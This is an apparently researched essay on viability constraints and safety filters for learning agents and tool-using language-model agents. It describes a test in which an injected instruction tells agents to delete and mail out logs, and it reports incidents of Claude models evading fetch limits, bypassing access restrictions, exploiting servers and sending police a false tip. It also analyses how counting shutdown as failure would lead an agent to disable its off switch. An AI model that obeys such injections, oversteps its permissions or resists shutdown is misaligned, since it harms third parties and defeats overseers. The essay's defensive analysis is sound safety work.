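| Rounds | Mistakes | Average risk per round | Survival if each mistake carries a 10% risk | Survival if each mistake carries a risk of 1/T |
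|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 35% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.003% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | practically 0 | 99.9% |

The agent improves by the usual standard, since its average risk approaches zero, yet it becomes increasingly certain to cause a catastrophe. Its chance of survival improves only if the risk of each mistake also falls fast enough.

#### When asking is not enough

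Plaut, Zhu and Russell first prove that if the number of questions to the mentor grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the mentor is always safe. An algorithm that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate is therefore nearly certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk and the other has a small risk, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored. In one version of the construction, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But if the agent guesses wrong in half of the unexplored sections, it takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of survival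 is about 1 in 77,000.

This worst case arises only when the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. When the policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could learn if no mistake were fatal, both the regret and the share of rounds with a question approach zero. It is enough that the class has a finite VC dimension and that the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. It is 1 for rules of the form "brake if the wall is closer than some distance". In the construction above, it equals the number of sections, which grows without limit. If an adversary can pick each input exactly, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension instead, which is a stricter condition.

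The agent must also be able to transfer what it learns. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call their assumption local generalisation:

| μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′)) | ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

In words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation x′ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now, and L limits how fast the risk grows with the distance between the two situations. The algorithm combines an ordinary learner, which predicts the mentor's action, with a familiarity check. If the mentor has never taken the predicted action in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent asks the mentor for help. The learner keeps mistakes rare and the check limits the harm from each one, the combination shown in the last column of the table.

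#### Irreversible dynamics

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its own actions determine which states it meets next. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show that it can under similar assumptions, with infinitely many states and no resets. They compare the agent's reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently. If the agent enters a trap the mentor would have avoided, the reward it loses at every later step therefore counts against it.

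The proof shows that an agent that reliably avoids catastrophe also can't drift into states much worse than the mentor's. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. This includes a function under which a move towards worse states is itself the catastrophe. The total reward lost over T steps is then at most T + 1 times the bound on regret from catastrophe.

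The main practical difficulty is the number of questions the agent may need to ask its mentor. The upper limit on this number grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the limit for a million steps is questions on 3% of steps with one dimension and 53% with ten. With ten dimensions, the share falls to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial data set could reduce the number of questions significantly, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space of situations.

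These results weaken premise 2 considerably. Nobody has to know the consequences of every action, as long as a mentor knows a safe action in each new situation and the agent can tell which situations are new. The theorem assumes the agent can tell, because it assumes the agent measures distances between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The robot that spilled the stiffer bags of M&M's probably failed because it didn't recognize that the situation was new.

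#### Mentors who make mistakes

An agent that matches its mentor also matches the mentor's accident rate. If the mentor would have a 90% chance of getting through the whole period safely, the theorem guarantees the agent a chance of about 90%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want a mentor who is almost always safe in high-stakes uses, and suggest that it may be better not to use AI where no such mentor exists. Kosoy allows the advisor to be inefficient but requires that it never enter a trap.

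It is safer for an agent to ask its mentor "What would you do here?" than "May I do this?", although the second question takes less of the mentor's time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter observe that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and would never occur to them, and that they might not recognise the danger if they were shown the sequence. Their agent, Mentee, asks the first question. It leaves all exploration to the mentor and is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks approaches zero.

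### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

An agent can also protect itself by taking seriously the possibility that something new will be disastrous. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an ideal agent that does this without any measure of distance between situations. At each step, it proceeds as follows:

1. It updates its belief in every world model on a possibly infinite list, according to how well each has predicted the observations and rewards so far.
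2. It ranks the models by belief and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share β of its belief.
3. It evaluates each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of the kept models predicts, and selects the policy for which this worst case is best.
4. It decides whether to ask the mentor. For this, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the expected reward of the mentor's policy in that world. It asks if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

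For instance, suppose the agent has three world models and can choose between a new action and a familiar one.

| World model | Belief | Value of the new action | Value of the familiar action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | .9 | .6 |
| 2 | 7% | .1 | .6 |
| 3 | 3% | 0 | .6 |

An agent that averages over the models expects about .82 from the new action and takes it. With β = .95, the pessimistic agent keeps models 1 and 2. Its worst case for the new action is then .1, so the agent chooses the familiar action. With β = .8, it keeps only model 1 and takes the new action.

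#### The theorem about precedent

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. With probability approaching 1 as β approaches 1, the agent never takes the action that makes E happen for the first time, though the mentor may.

The proof uses an imaginary twin of the true world model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Because their predictions are the same until then, the twin's weight stays a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight as long as E hasn't happened. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the kept models, and every policy that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another policy or, if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor.

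The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. But the twin must be on the agent's list of models, so a program must be able to detect E within the computing time and memory that the list allows. The required pessimism can also be extreme. The theorem guarantees a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model. If w is 1% and c is 1 in 1,000, a 99% guarantee requires β = .9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would raise w. More complicated events tend to have a smaller c, so no single value of β below 1 covers them all.

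Whether the theorem helps keep an agent in the viable set depends on the choice of event E. Suppose E is the collision between the car and the wall. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, the collision is already inevitable. Just before it happens, every option is worth zero, so the agent hands the controls to the mentor. The car hits the wall under the mentor's control, so the theorem still holds. The theorem protects the car only if E is the earlier event of becoming unable to stop. A program can easily check for that event in a car, but recognising the point of no return in an open-ended task may take more computation than the agent's models allow.

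A pessimistic agent can still be useful. Cohen and Hutter prove that its expected reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of it asking a question approaches zero. It can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses by tossing a coin and heads gives twice the reward of tails, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. These results do not establish how long the agent takes to reach this performance.

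Nobody can run this agent with a broad list of models, because it would have to compare a vast number of programs with its entire history and then search all policies for the one with the best worst case over an unlimited future. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is practical only for very simple lists and hope it can be approximated. An ensemble of neural networks trained on uneventful records would probably lack the twin model that the theorem requires.

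### Unprecedented events and low data density

Cohen and Hutter's theorem and the Lyapunov density model both restrain an agent in unfamiliar situations. The Lyapunov density model uses density to measure how unfamiliar a single state and action are, while the theorem depends on whether an event has happened before, and that event can depend on the whole history.

| Case | Low data density | Unprecedented event |
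|---|---|---|
| A hundred routine payments empty an account for the first time | Not detected if the state omits the balance | Detected if the models can track the total |
| A failure that happened once in a million steps | Still unfamiliar | No longer unprecedented |
| A failure that fills the records | Familiar | No longer unprecedented |
| The agent's thousandth step | Familiar if the state omits the time | Unprecedented and unavoidable |

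Precedent does better in the first row, because the pessimistic agent can give weight to a model in which emptying the account is a disaster. The twin models have significant weight only for events that are simple to describe, so the agent doesn't need to treat every long sequence as suspicious, as it would with a density threshold on whole histories.

The last row shows the drawback. Everything the agent does is new in some respect, and some firsts, such as reaching step 1,000, are simple and inevitable. If the agent takes seriously a model in which all reward ends at that step, every option there has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent has to ask the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent asks only finitely many times, but they give no upper limit on how many.

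Bad precedents undermine both, but at different speeds. A failure becomes dense only after many repetitions, while a single occurrence removes the theorem's protection, even if the mentor caused it. This is because any reward the agent receives afterwards refutes the twin model that predicted no reward. The agent then avoids a repetition only if its remaining models predict that the event leads to low reward.

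## Applying the constraint to language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent reads and writes text and calls tools, which are programs that search the web, edit files or make payments. A car's position, speed and a map of the obstacles are enough to define its viable set, but designers of a language-model agent first have to decide what counts as its state, actions, dynamics and failure set. Premise 1 was that they can do this for the harms that matter.

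### Conversations as dynamical systems

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a running language model as several nested dynamical systems. The outermost system is the exchange between the model and its environment, which Bajcsy and Fisac describe similarly. The state of this system is the context, the text the model currently has to work with.

The model produces each reply one token at a time, and this process can have a viable set too. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) presents BRT-Align, a method that identifies internal states of the model from which unsafe text will follow. BRT-Align steers the model away when it comes near those states and otherwise leaves its text alone. The failure set here is unsafe text. That suits a chatbot, but the harm from an agent's command can depend on facts outside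 the text, since the same command to delete a folder could remove temporary files or a company's only backup.

The user can also be the controller. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats prompts as the control inputs and the model as the system they control. It calls a model controllable if, from any starting prompt, some series of further prompts can bring a measured property of its output, such as length or formality, to any desired value. Current models were rarely controllable in this sense, even on simple tasks. A safety mechanism that works by telling the model to behave differently may therefore fail. A filter between the model and its tools has an advantage because it can block a call whether or not the model follows instructions.

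Three recent designs place such a mechanism around an agent, and each defines the agent's state differently. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues) uses the model's representation of what it has read. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses a few facts that engineers select. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) uses statistics about the agent's recent behaviour.

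| | Pandya and colleagues | Baheri and Wei | Marín and Chaudhary |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The model's encoding of recent text | The truth values of a few facts | Behaviour statistics and the current alarm thresholds |
| Action | A piece of text | A type of tool call | Tightening a threshold or stopping the agent |
| Dynamics | A simulator | Probabilities estimated from logs | Drift in the agent's behaviour |
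| Failure set | A bad outcome, such as a collision | A harmful call that nobody can undo | Statistics outside their limits |

### A guardrail in the model's own representation

Pandya and colleagues define failure by what happens in the world. For example, if a shopping assistant must keep a user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living, the safety margin is the balance minus that cost. The agent never observes the world completely, so the guardrail uses an encoding of recent observations and outputs. Several real states may fit the same encoding, in which case the strict definition of viability requires all of them to stay out of the failure set.

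Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a retrained version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. During training it writes actions token by token, a simulator carries them out, and the discounted safety equation turns the outcomes into values. In use, it works like other safety filters, except that it has to write the replacement for a rejected action as text. It picks each token with a probability proportional to

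exp( (Q_b + β·Q_s) / T ),

where Q_b is the ordinary language model's score for the token, Q_s is its safety value, β sets the weight of safety and T sets the amount of randomness. The first term keeps the replacement readable. ReGuard needs only the agent's outputs, so the same guardrail can protect different agents.

#### Steering by text

In the main test, a simulated car drove among obstacles. The guardrail received a written description of the car's position and the distances to the obstacles, and it could steer left or right or go straight. Hitting an obstacle or leaving the road counted as failure. In the results below, each system steered at every step.

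| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training method with full knowledge of the state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's verdict about each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the version that knew the exact state, so a written description can carry most of the information needed to determine a viable set. GPT-5 judged recoverability poorly, rejecting 94% of the actions after which the best driver could still have stayed safe. ReGuard rejected only 1%. But ReGuard also rated as safe 44% of the actions from which its own fallback went on to fail, which is the more dangerous error.

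Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well a current model would judge the same actions without special training.

A second experiment tested how early a guardrail has to act. Pandya and colleagues trained a filter in the style of LlamaGuard, which blocks unsafe outputs, to recognise actions that lead to failure in the very next state. Its only response was to stop, which ended the simulation. This filter therefore had the fewest failures, but the car reached the goal no more often than with no filter at all. Adding a skilled recovery policy made little difference, since the filter usually detected the danger too late for recovery. ReGuard learns the filter and the recovery policy together, and it had the highest success rate with all three agents it protected.

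#### Emptying a shopping cart

The shopping test shows an unrecoverable state in a setting without physics. A cart holds seven items totaling $469.89. The user's budget is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. Without a guardrail, Llama-3.1-8B removed items priced at $68.50, $23.95, $14.47, $34.00 and $209.99, in that order, and checked out with $118.98 worth of items still in the cart.

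The third removal, of the $14.47 item, made it impossible for the agent to get under the budget, although it had two removals left. Before that, the agent could still have finished with the items at $14.47 and $16.99, a total of $31.46. Afterward, the two cheapest remaining items cost $50.99 together. ReGuard and GPT-4o both finished at $40.94.

Pandya and colleagues ran this test on eight starting carts. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded on seven, and the three untrained Llama models on four or five. GPT-4o therefore matched ReGuard, a purpose-built guardrail, without any safety training for the task. Pandya and colleagues suggest that a large model may already be able to recover in tasks that are common on the web. With only eight carts, though, one cart changes the success rate by 12.5 percentage points.

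The method needs a simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agent don't have one. Simulating a shopping budget takes little more than arithmetic. An agent that writes to strangers would need a simulator that predicts how they respond and whether the response harms anyone. ReGuard also learns one fixed failure set, so it has to be retrained when a rule is added.

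### A certificate computed from logs

Baheri and Wei replace the simulator with logs of past tasks. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent has write permission" or "the agent has made a call that cannot be undone". A program works out from the transcript which facts are true, and this combination of truth values serves as an abstraction of the full state. The actions are types of tool call, including HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the task. The safety filter is a table of the calls permitted for each combination of facts, and it must keep the probability of reaching the failure set within T calls below a chosen budget ε.

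The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

1. The current facts and the chosen call fix the probabilities of the next combination of facts, and nothing else in the transcript matters. This is the Markov assumption.
2. Failure is permanent.
3. HALT is available in every state that is not a failure, and it always ends the task safely.
4. The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model made it.

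Under the third assumption, every non-failure state is viable because the agent can halt. The remaining question is which actions to permit.

#### Worst-case value iteration

For each combination of facts s and each call a, the logs provide the frequencies of the outcomes. The true probabilities may differ, so Baheri and Wei surround the frequencies with a confidence set C(s, a), which contains every distribution within a distance β of them. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences, and

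β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2)·R/δ ) ).

Here n is the number of recorded uses of the call in that state, k ≥ 2 is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of state-call pairs with an uncertain outcome, and δ is the accepted chance that any of the sets misses the truth. The program then computes the risk V over 1, 2, 3 and more calls:

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted a of max over p in C(s, a) of Σ p(s′)·Vₖ₋₁(s′),

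where k now counts the remaining calls. V is always 1 in the failure set and 0 after HALT. The calculation for random outcomes described earlier took the best available action, because there the controller was trying to survive. This one takes the worst permitted action, because the model behind the filter might choose any of them. It also takes the worst probabilities that the logs leave open.

Suppose there are 100 state-call pairs, δ is 5%, and a call has three possible outcomes, one of them harmful. If 1% of 1,000 recorded uses ended in harm, β is about .137. The worst case adds half of β to the observed 1% harm rate, so the calculation uses a risk of about 7.9%. With 10,000 recorded uses and the same frequencies, it uses a risk of about 3.2%.

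If the logs contain too few uses of a call, the program allows any probabilities over its possible outcomes. A call that might cause harm then counts as certain to cause it, even if the logs contain no failures. A familiarity constraint would block every rare call, but this filter can permit one if none of its listed outcomes leads to harm.

An agent's earlier results also influence which calls end up in the log, so Baheri and Wei fix n in advance, use exactly the first n outcomes and discard the rest. Their theorem states that, with confidence 1 − δ, no agent behind the filter has a higher probability of failure than the computed V. This covers agents that remember the whole transcript and agents that try to cause harm. A company could replace its model with a newer one and keep the certificate, as long as the tools, the permissions and the definition of harm stay the same.

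#### Seven agents in a file system

Baheri and Wei tested the filter in a simulated file system with tools to read, write, delete and send files and to change permissions. The abstraction recorded four facts: whether the agent was in a protected directory, could write there, had received confirmation, and had issued a destructive call. The agent had to obtain confirmation and then change a file in the protected directory. Harm meant altering or deleting protected files without confirmation, or deleting files elsewhere and then sending something out.

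The logs came from a scripted agent that never took either harmful route. Baheri and Wei then tested the same filter on that agent and on six set-ups of Qwen2.5, a family of small open models from Alibaba. In 39 of each agent's 150 episodes, the first file contained a prompt injection, a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the filter blocked a call, the model could try again, but four blocked calls in a row ended the task.

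| Agent | Unsafe without filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in failure, which puts each agent's failure rate below 2% and the average below 0.29% at 95% confidence. Without the filter, the largest model had followed the hidden instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. The filter stopped every injected deletion without lowering that model's success rate. The mid-sized model became more useful with the filter. It tended to change permissions before it had confirmation, and after a refusal it often went back to get it. The smallest model always started with the forbidden call and never completed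 the task.

#### What the engineers supply

The probabilities come from the logs, but engineers choose the facts, decide which combinations count as failures and list every possible outcome of each call. Baheri and Wei state that listing extra outcomes is harmless because it only makes the filter stricter, but that the guarantee no longer holds if a possible outcome is left out. In the experiment, the models replied only with the name of a tool, so the filter never had to evaluate the wording of a message or the content of a file.

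A test on the logs can expose some bad choices of facts. It checks whether the next combination of facts still depends on the previous one once the current one is known, which would violate the Markov assumption. In the file system, Baheri and Wei found no such dependence in the 15 state-call pairs with enough data. When they removed the fact about confirmation, they found it in 4 of 7 pairs. They stress that passing the test does not show that the assumption holds.

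The earlier example of the $50,000 account shows why. Suppose the agent pays invoices of $500 and the only fact tracked is whether the balance is at least $10,000. The first 80 payments leave the fact true and the 81st makes it false. The outcome of a payment thus depends on how many came before, which violates the assumption. But the test compares different previous states, and here the previous state is the same whenever the balance is at least $10,000, so the test would not detect the violation.

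Engineers can allow for a limited violation by declaring a tolerance η, which widens the confidence sets and raises the bound by at most T·η/2. For a task of ten calls (T = 10), a tolerance of .01 adds at most 5 percentage points. The largest difference measured in the file system was .08, well within the range expected from chance alone. If that difference were real, a tolerance large enough to cover it could add as much as 40 points, far more than the experiment's risk budget of 5%.

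More facts would make the assumption more plausible, but each one doubles the number of combinations. Four facts give 16 combinations and twenty give more than a million, most of which the logs would never cover. The filter would then have to block any call that might cause harm in those uncovered combinations.

### A viable set that contains the off switch

Marín and Chaudhary observe that an agent can have permission for everything it does and still become dangerous as its behaviour drifts. Their Agent Viability Framework sets limits on three quantities: how far the agent's recent transactions and tool calls have moved from a reference pattern, measured by KL divergence; how differently the system treats different groups of customers; and a measure of stability. The failure set contains the states in which at least one limit is broken.

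The framework summarises the three in a viability index,

VI = 0.5·d₁ + 0.3·d₂ + 0.2·d₃,

where each d is the remaining distance to a limit as a fraction of that limit, cut off at −1 and 1. It also fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index and predicts when it will reach zero. An index of 0.6 that falls by 0.017 per second would reach zero in about 35 seconds.

However, an average can hide a violation. If drift is 20% over its limit and the other two distances are 0.9, the index is still 0.35. Marín and Chaudhary therefore also check each limit separately. They call the predicted time conservative because, apart from errors in fitting the line, it is never shorter than the true time to the first violation. That is the wrong direction for a safety warning, because overestimating the remaining time delays the alarm.

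When the index gets low, a controller can tighten the alarm thresholds or stop the agent, but it can never loosen a threshold. Marín and Chaudhary prove that their viable set is never empty by adding all stopped states to the permitted set and stopping the agent whenever it reaches a limit. They call the theorem "deliberately weak", and it would hold for any agent with an off switch. A useful agent has to stay within its limits while it keeps working, so tightening would have to counteract drift faster than drift occurs. They don't test this condition. They work through two attack scenarios mathematically and leave quantitative evaluation to later work.

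One of these scenarios again requires a list. A single transfer of $4,800 is ordinary, but five in a row to the same destination may be an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold. The viability index stays healthy throughout the attack. A separate component blocks the last transfer because it matches a known fraud pattern, which someone had to describe beforehand.

The file-system certificate and the Agent Viability Framework both rely on a safe stop. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses in practice. When a classifier detects that a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending a test does little harm. But the car in the driving experiment kept moving whether or not the guardrail produced any output,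 and an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave both copies unusable.

### Unintended actions on real websites

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the failure before the agent started. Real incidents are a harder test because the harmful action may be one that nobody listed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some of them run by government agencies, in ways the company had not intended. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and sorts the actions into four categories. For each category, we can ask which fact a filter would have needed to track.

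| What Claude did | Fact that would mark it as a failure | What checking the fact requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw | The agent controls a machine that nobody gave it | Recognising an attack inside a web request |
| Submitted a sensitive form | The agent has sent a false or unauthorised statement | Knowing what is true and who authorised it |
| Got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee | The agent holds data it had no right to obtain | Knowing the terms of access |
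| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool | The agent has reached an address that the limits exclude | Recording the final address of each page |

Security engineers would probably have listed unauthorised control of a server, although a filter that receives only "fetch a web page" could not detect it. In the link-shortening cases, a program can easily record where a link leads, but someone would first have to think of this detour. The linked page may also be harmless, in which case the only thing wrong is that the agent evaded a limit.

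#### The false tip

The best-documented case involves Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, it used a form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It wrote that it had seen someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

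Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given the model a list of forbidden actions: logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. The list did not cover submitting forms in general.

An engineer could add "the agent has submitted a form" to the list of failures, which is easy to check. But search boxes and booking pages are forms too, so a filter that treated every submission as a failure would block much of what people want from a web agent. "The agent has told the authorities something false" describes the harm better, but checking it would require a program to determine what is true. "The agent has submitted a form to the police" is narrow and easy to check. This rule is obvious after the incident, but the people who wrote the list did not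 include it.

A certificate like Baheri and Wei's would not have closed this gap. If engineers had turned Anthropic's list into tracked facts, the state after sending the tip would have counted as safe, so the filter would have permitted the tip and the statistics would have included the run as a safe one. Likewise, a record of no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes covers only the outcomes that the experimenters defined as unsafe.

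#### Permission and false facts

Some violations depend on what the agent has permission to do. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. Breaking into computers on the simulated network was part of the task, so a break-in was a violation only if the computer belonged to someone else.

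Designers can express this as a set of states by listing what the agent may touch and treating everything else as a failure. The list can be complete even if nobody has thought of every harm, because it forbids unforeseen targets by default. This works well for a test network with known addresses, but it would not have worked for a task on randomly selected web pages, because nobody knows in advance which pages the agent will need.

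Even a complete list fails if the recorded facts are wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A filter that relied on the instructions would have permitted attacks on any address, because it would have treated every address as simulated. It could have caught the error by testing the connection.

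Premise 1 also requires that an overseer can observe the failures. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of these four incidents. The company later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The police tip went undetected or unreported for about two months, a delay the police called unacceptable. A filter has to recognise a failure before the tool call goes out, with much less information than investigators have afterwards.

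The premise therefore holds best for agents with a narrow task and a fixed set of tools, where failures are things like overspending, deleting files or leaving an approved network. It holds least well for agents on the open web, where most possible harms depend on what a message means and who reads it.

### Harms that are hard to write as states

More careful listing would help with the police form. Other harms resist a failure set even when everyone knows about them.

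Diffuse harms are the sum of many small contributions. One false tip wastes a minute of a police officer's time, but thousands could keep the police from noticing the real ones. An agent that sends one tip can't tell from its own history how many others have arrived. Designers could include the total in the state if all the agents shared a counter. They would also have to choose a total that counts as failure, even though the tip that reaches it does hardly more damage than the one before.

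The file-system certificate covers ten tool calls, so it doesn't cover a harm that appears a month after the task ends unless the engineers forbid an earlier event that leads to that harm. They can do this when they know what leads to it, as with deleting a backup. When they don't know, they also lack the data to find out. Marín and Chaudhary note that fraud investigations and regulatory decisions can take hours to months to establish whether blocking or allowing an action was right. By then the agent may have repeated the action many times.

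People sometimes disagree about whether a state is a failure at all. The Agent Viability Framework raises an alarm when the system blocks one group of customers much more often than the rest. Some people will consider any large gap unfair, while others will object only if differences in actual fraud rates don't explain it. A safety value function can express degrees of harm, but someone still has to decide where its zero line goes. Pandya and colleagues leave it to future work to build guardrails that adapt to different stakeholders' needs.

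The cautious answer is to count a state as a failure if anyone affected objects to it. This works as long as some course of action satisfies everyone. But suppose an agent screens payments for a bank. Letting a suspicious payment through is a failure to the bank, and blocking a legitimate one is a failure to the customer. If the agent cannot tell which kind it has, either decision risks a failure. The only other option is to hand the case to a human, but if the payment is rent due today, the delay may also be a failure.

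## Whose continuation is protected, and who must choose it

Premise 4 was that an agent will take a safe continuation if one exists, or that its overseers will make it do so. In the six-state system, C is viable because the agent can move from there to B, even though it can also move to D, which is fatal. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) treats choosing suitable controls at each time step as a separate problem, which managers still face once they know the viable set.

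### A more capable agent has a larger viable set

Suppose engineers give an agent new actions and change nothing else. Every safe course that the agent had before is still available, so every state that was viable remains viable. In symbols, if a larger set of actions U′ contains all of U, then

V(U) ⊆ V(U′).

New actions can also turn unrecoverable states into viable ones. If D gains a move to A, D becomes viable, and so does E, which leads to D. The viable set grows from {A, B, C} to {A, B, C, D, E}, and the filter now permits the move from C to D that it used to block. If a car's brakes deliver 8 m/s² rather than 5, it needs only 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so it is viable at 30 metres.

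The same effect works in reverse. In a simulation in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, noise can damage an agent that moves around a ring, and the repair action is available only if the agent has enough budget for it. Across 64 combinations of noise and the budget required for a repair, the viable set ranged from 56 states to none.

The rule also holds for the robust viable set as long as the adversary's options stay the same, but often they don't. For example, an agent that gets an email account can email people for help, but attackers can then email the agent.

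For the car, a looser rule is correct, because a filter that ignored the better brakes would intervene 15 metres too early without preventing any collisions. An open-ended agent is more worrying because the viable set can grow while the agent becomes more dangerous. At A, the agent can currently only stay there. If it gains nine more moves that all lead to F, A remains viable, but an agent that picks among its ten moves at random now fails at the first step nine times out of ten.

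The way to recover can also be something nobody wants. An agent that has overspent could recover the money by breaking into someone else's account. If the designers didn't list theft as a failure, the overspending counts as recoverable. A more capable agent has more ways to recover that the designers didn't list as failures.

A way out may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, note that a person could in principle choose the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say they have the power to win. They therefore also define a version of power that depends on the best policy the agent knows, rather than the best one that exists. Viability can be corrected in the same way, so that a state should count as viable only if some known policy keeps the system safe from there.

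### Who enforces the safe course

A filter with an enforced fallback makes this correction because what it permits depends on its own fallback's abilities, not the agent's. If a more skilful driver takes the wheel, the filter still intervenes at 40 metres. Engineers can relax the rule by improving the fallback, and they can test the improvement first.

Suppose instead that the agent judges viability for itself, and approves the deletion of a database because it could rebuild the data from logs. Its overseers now depend on the agent being both able and willing to rebuild the data, and they can't fully verify either before the deletion. If the agent misunderstands the logs, the same mistake affects both the proposal and the approval, so the check adds little. Such errors can be large. In the driving test in *From Refusal to Recovery*, Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, recognised only 5% of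 the actions from which it then tried and failed to recover.

### Shutdown as failure or as safe stop

The agent's willingness matters most when the safe course is to stop. Suppose a human can switch off a working agent with a button. At each step, the agent can keep working or disable the button, and the human may then press the button if it still works. What the agent must do under the viability rule depends on what the designers count as failure.

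| What counts as failure | Viable states | Viable actions while the button works |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is off | Working, with or without a working button | Disable the button |
| Neither being off nor disabling the button | All | Keep working, or disable the button |
| The button is disabled | Working with a working button; off | Keep working |

If being off counts as a failure, a safety filter built on that specification would force the agent to disable the button, because the human might otherwise press it. If being off counts as a safe stop, the agent has no safety reason to resist shutdown. But the filter would still let it disable the button for another reason, such as finishing its task, so only the last specification protects the button.

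If the agent is driving a car, a filter designed to prevent collisions could justifiably delay shutdown until the car has stopped. Designers can avoid this conflict by building the fallback into the off switch, so that pressing it makes the car brake and then power down.

#### Agents defined by their own survival

Some recent definitions of agency use the system's own continuation as the condition to protect. According to *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, an agent needs a non-empty viable set, an identity that stays stable when small details are ignored, and actions that affect the outside world. In the paper's ring simulation, a state counts as safe if the agent has some budget left and no damage. The modeller chose this condition, and the paper says it establishes nothing about goals or real organisms.

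*Cognition spaces* (2026) measures agency by how strongly a system's expected future viability depends on its own policy. By this measure, a program has little agency if its operators keep it running whatever it does. The paper describes the artificial part as an instrument of human agency in some human-AI combinations, including those that use language models as collaborators. *A Matter of Time* (2026) connects goal-directedness with a living system's tendency to maintain the conditions for its own survival, but argues that agency also requires the system to adjust its behaviour to things that have not happened yet.

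These accounts describe what agents are and don't propose safety rules. A designer who copied such a viable set into a filter would get the first row of the table above, in which the agent must disable its off switch.

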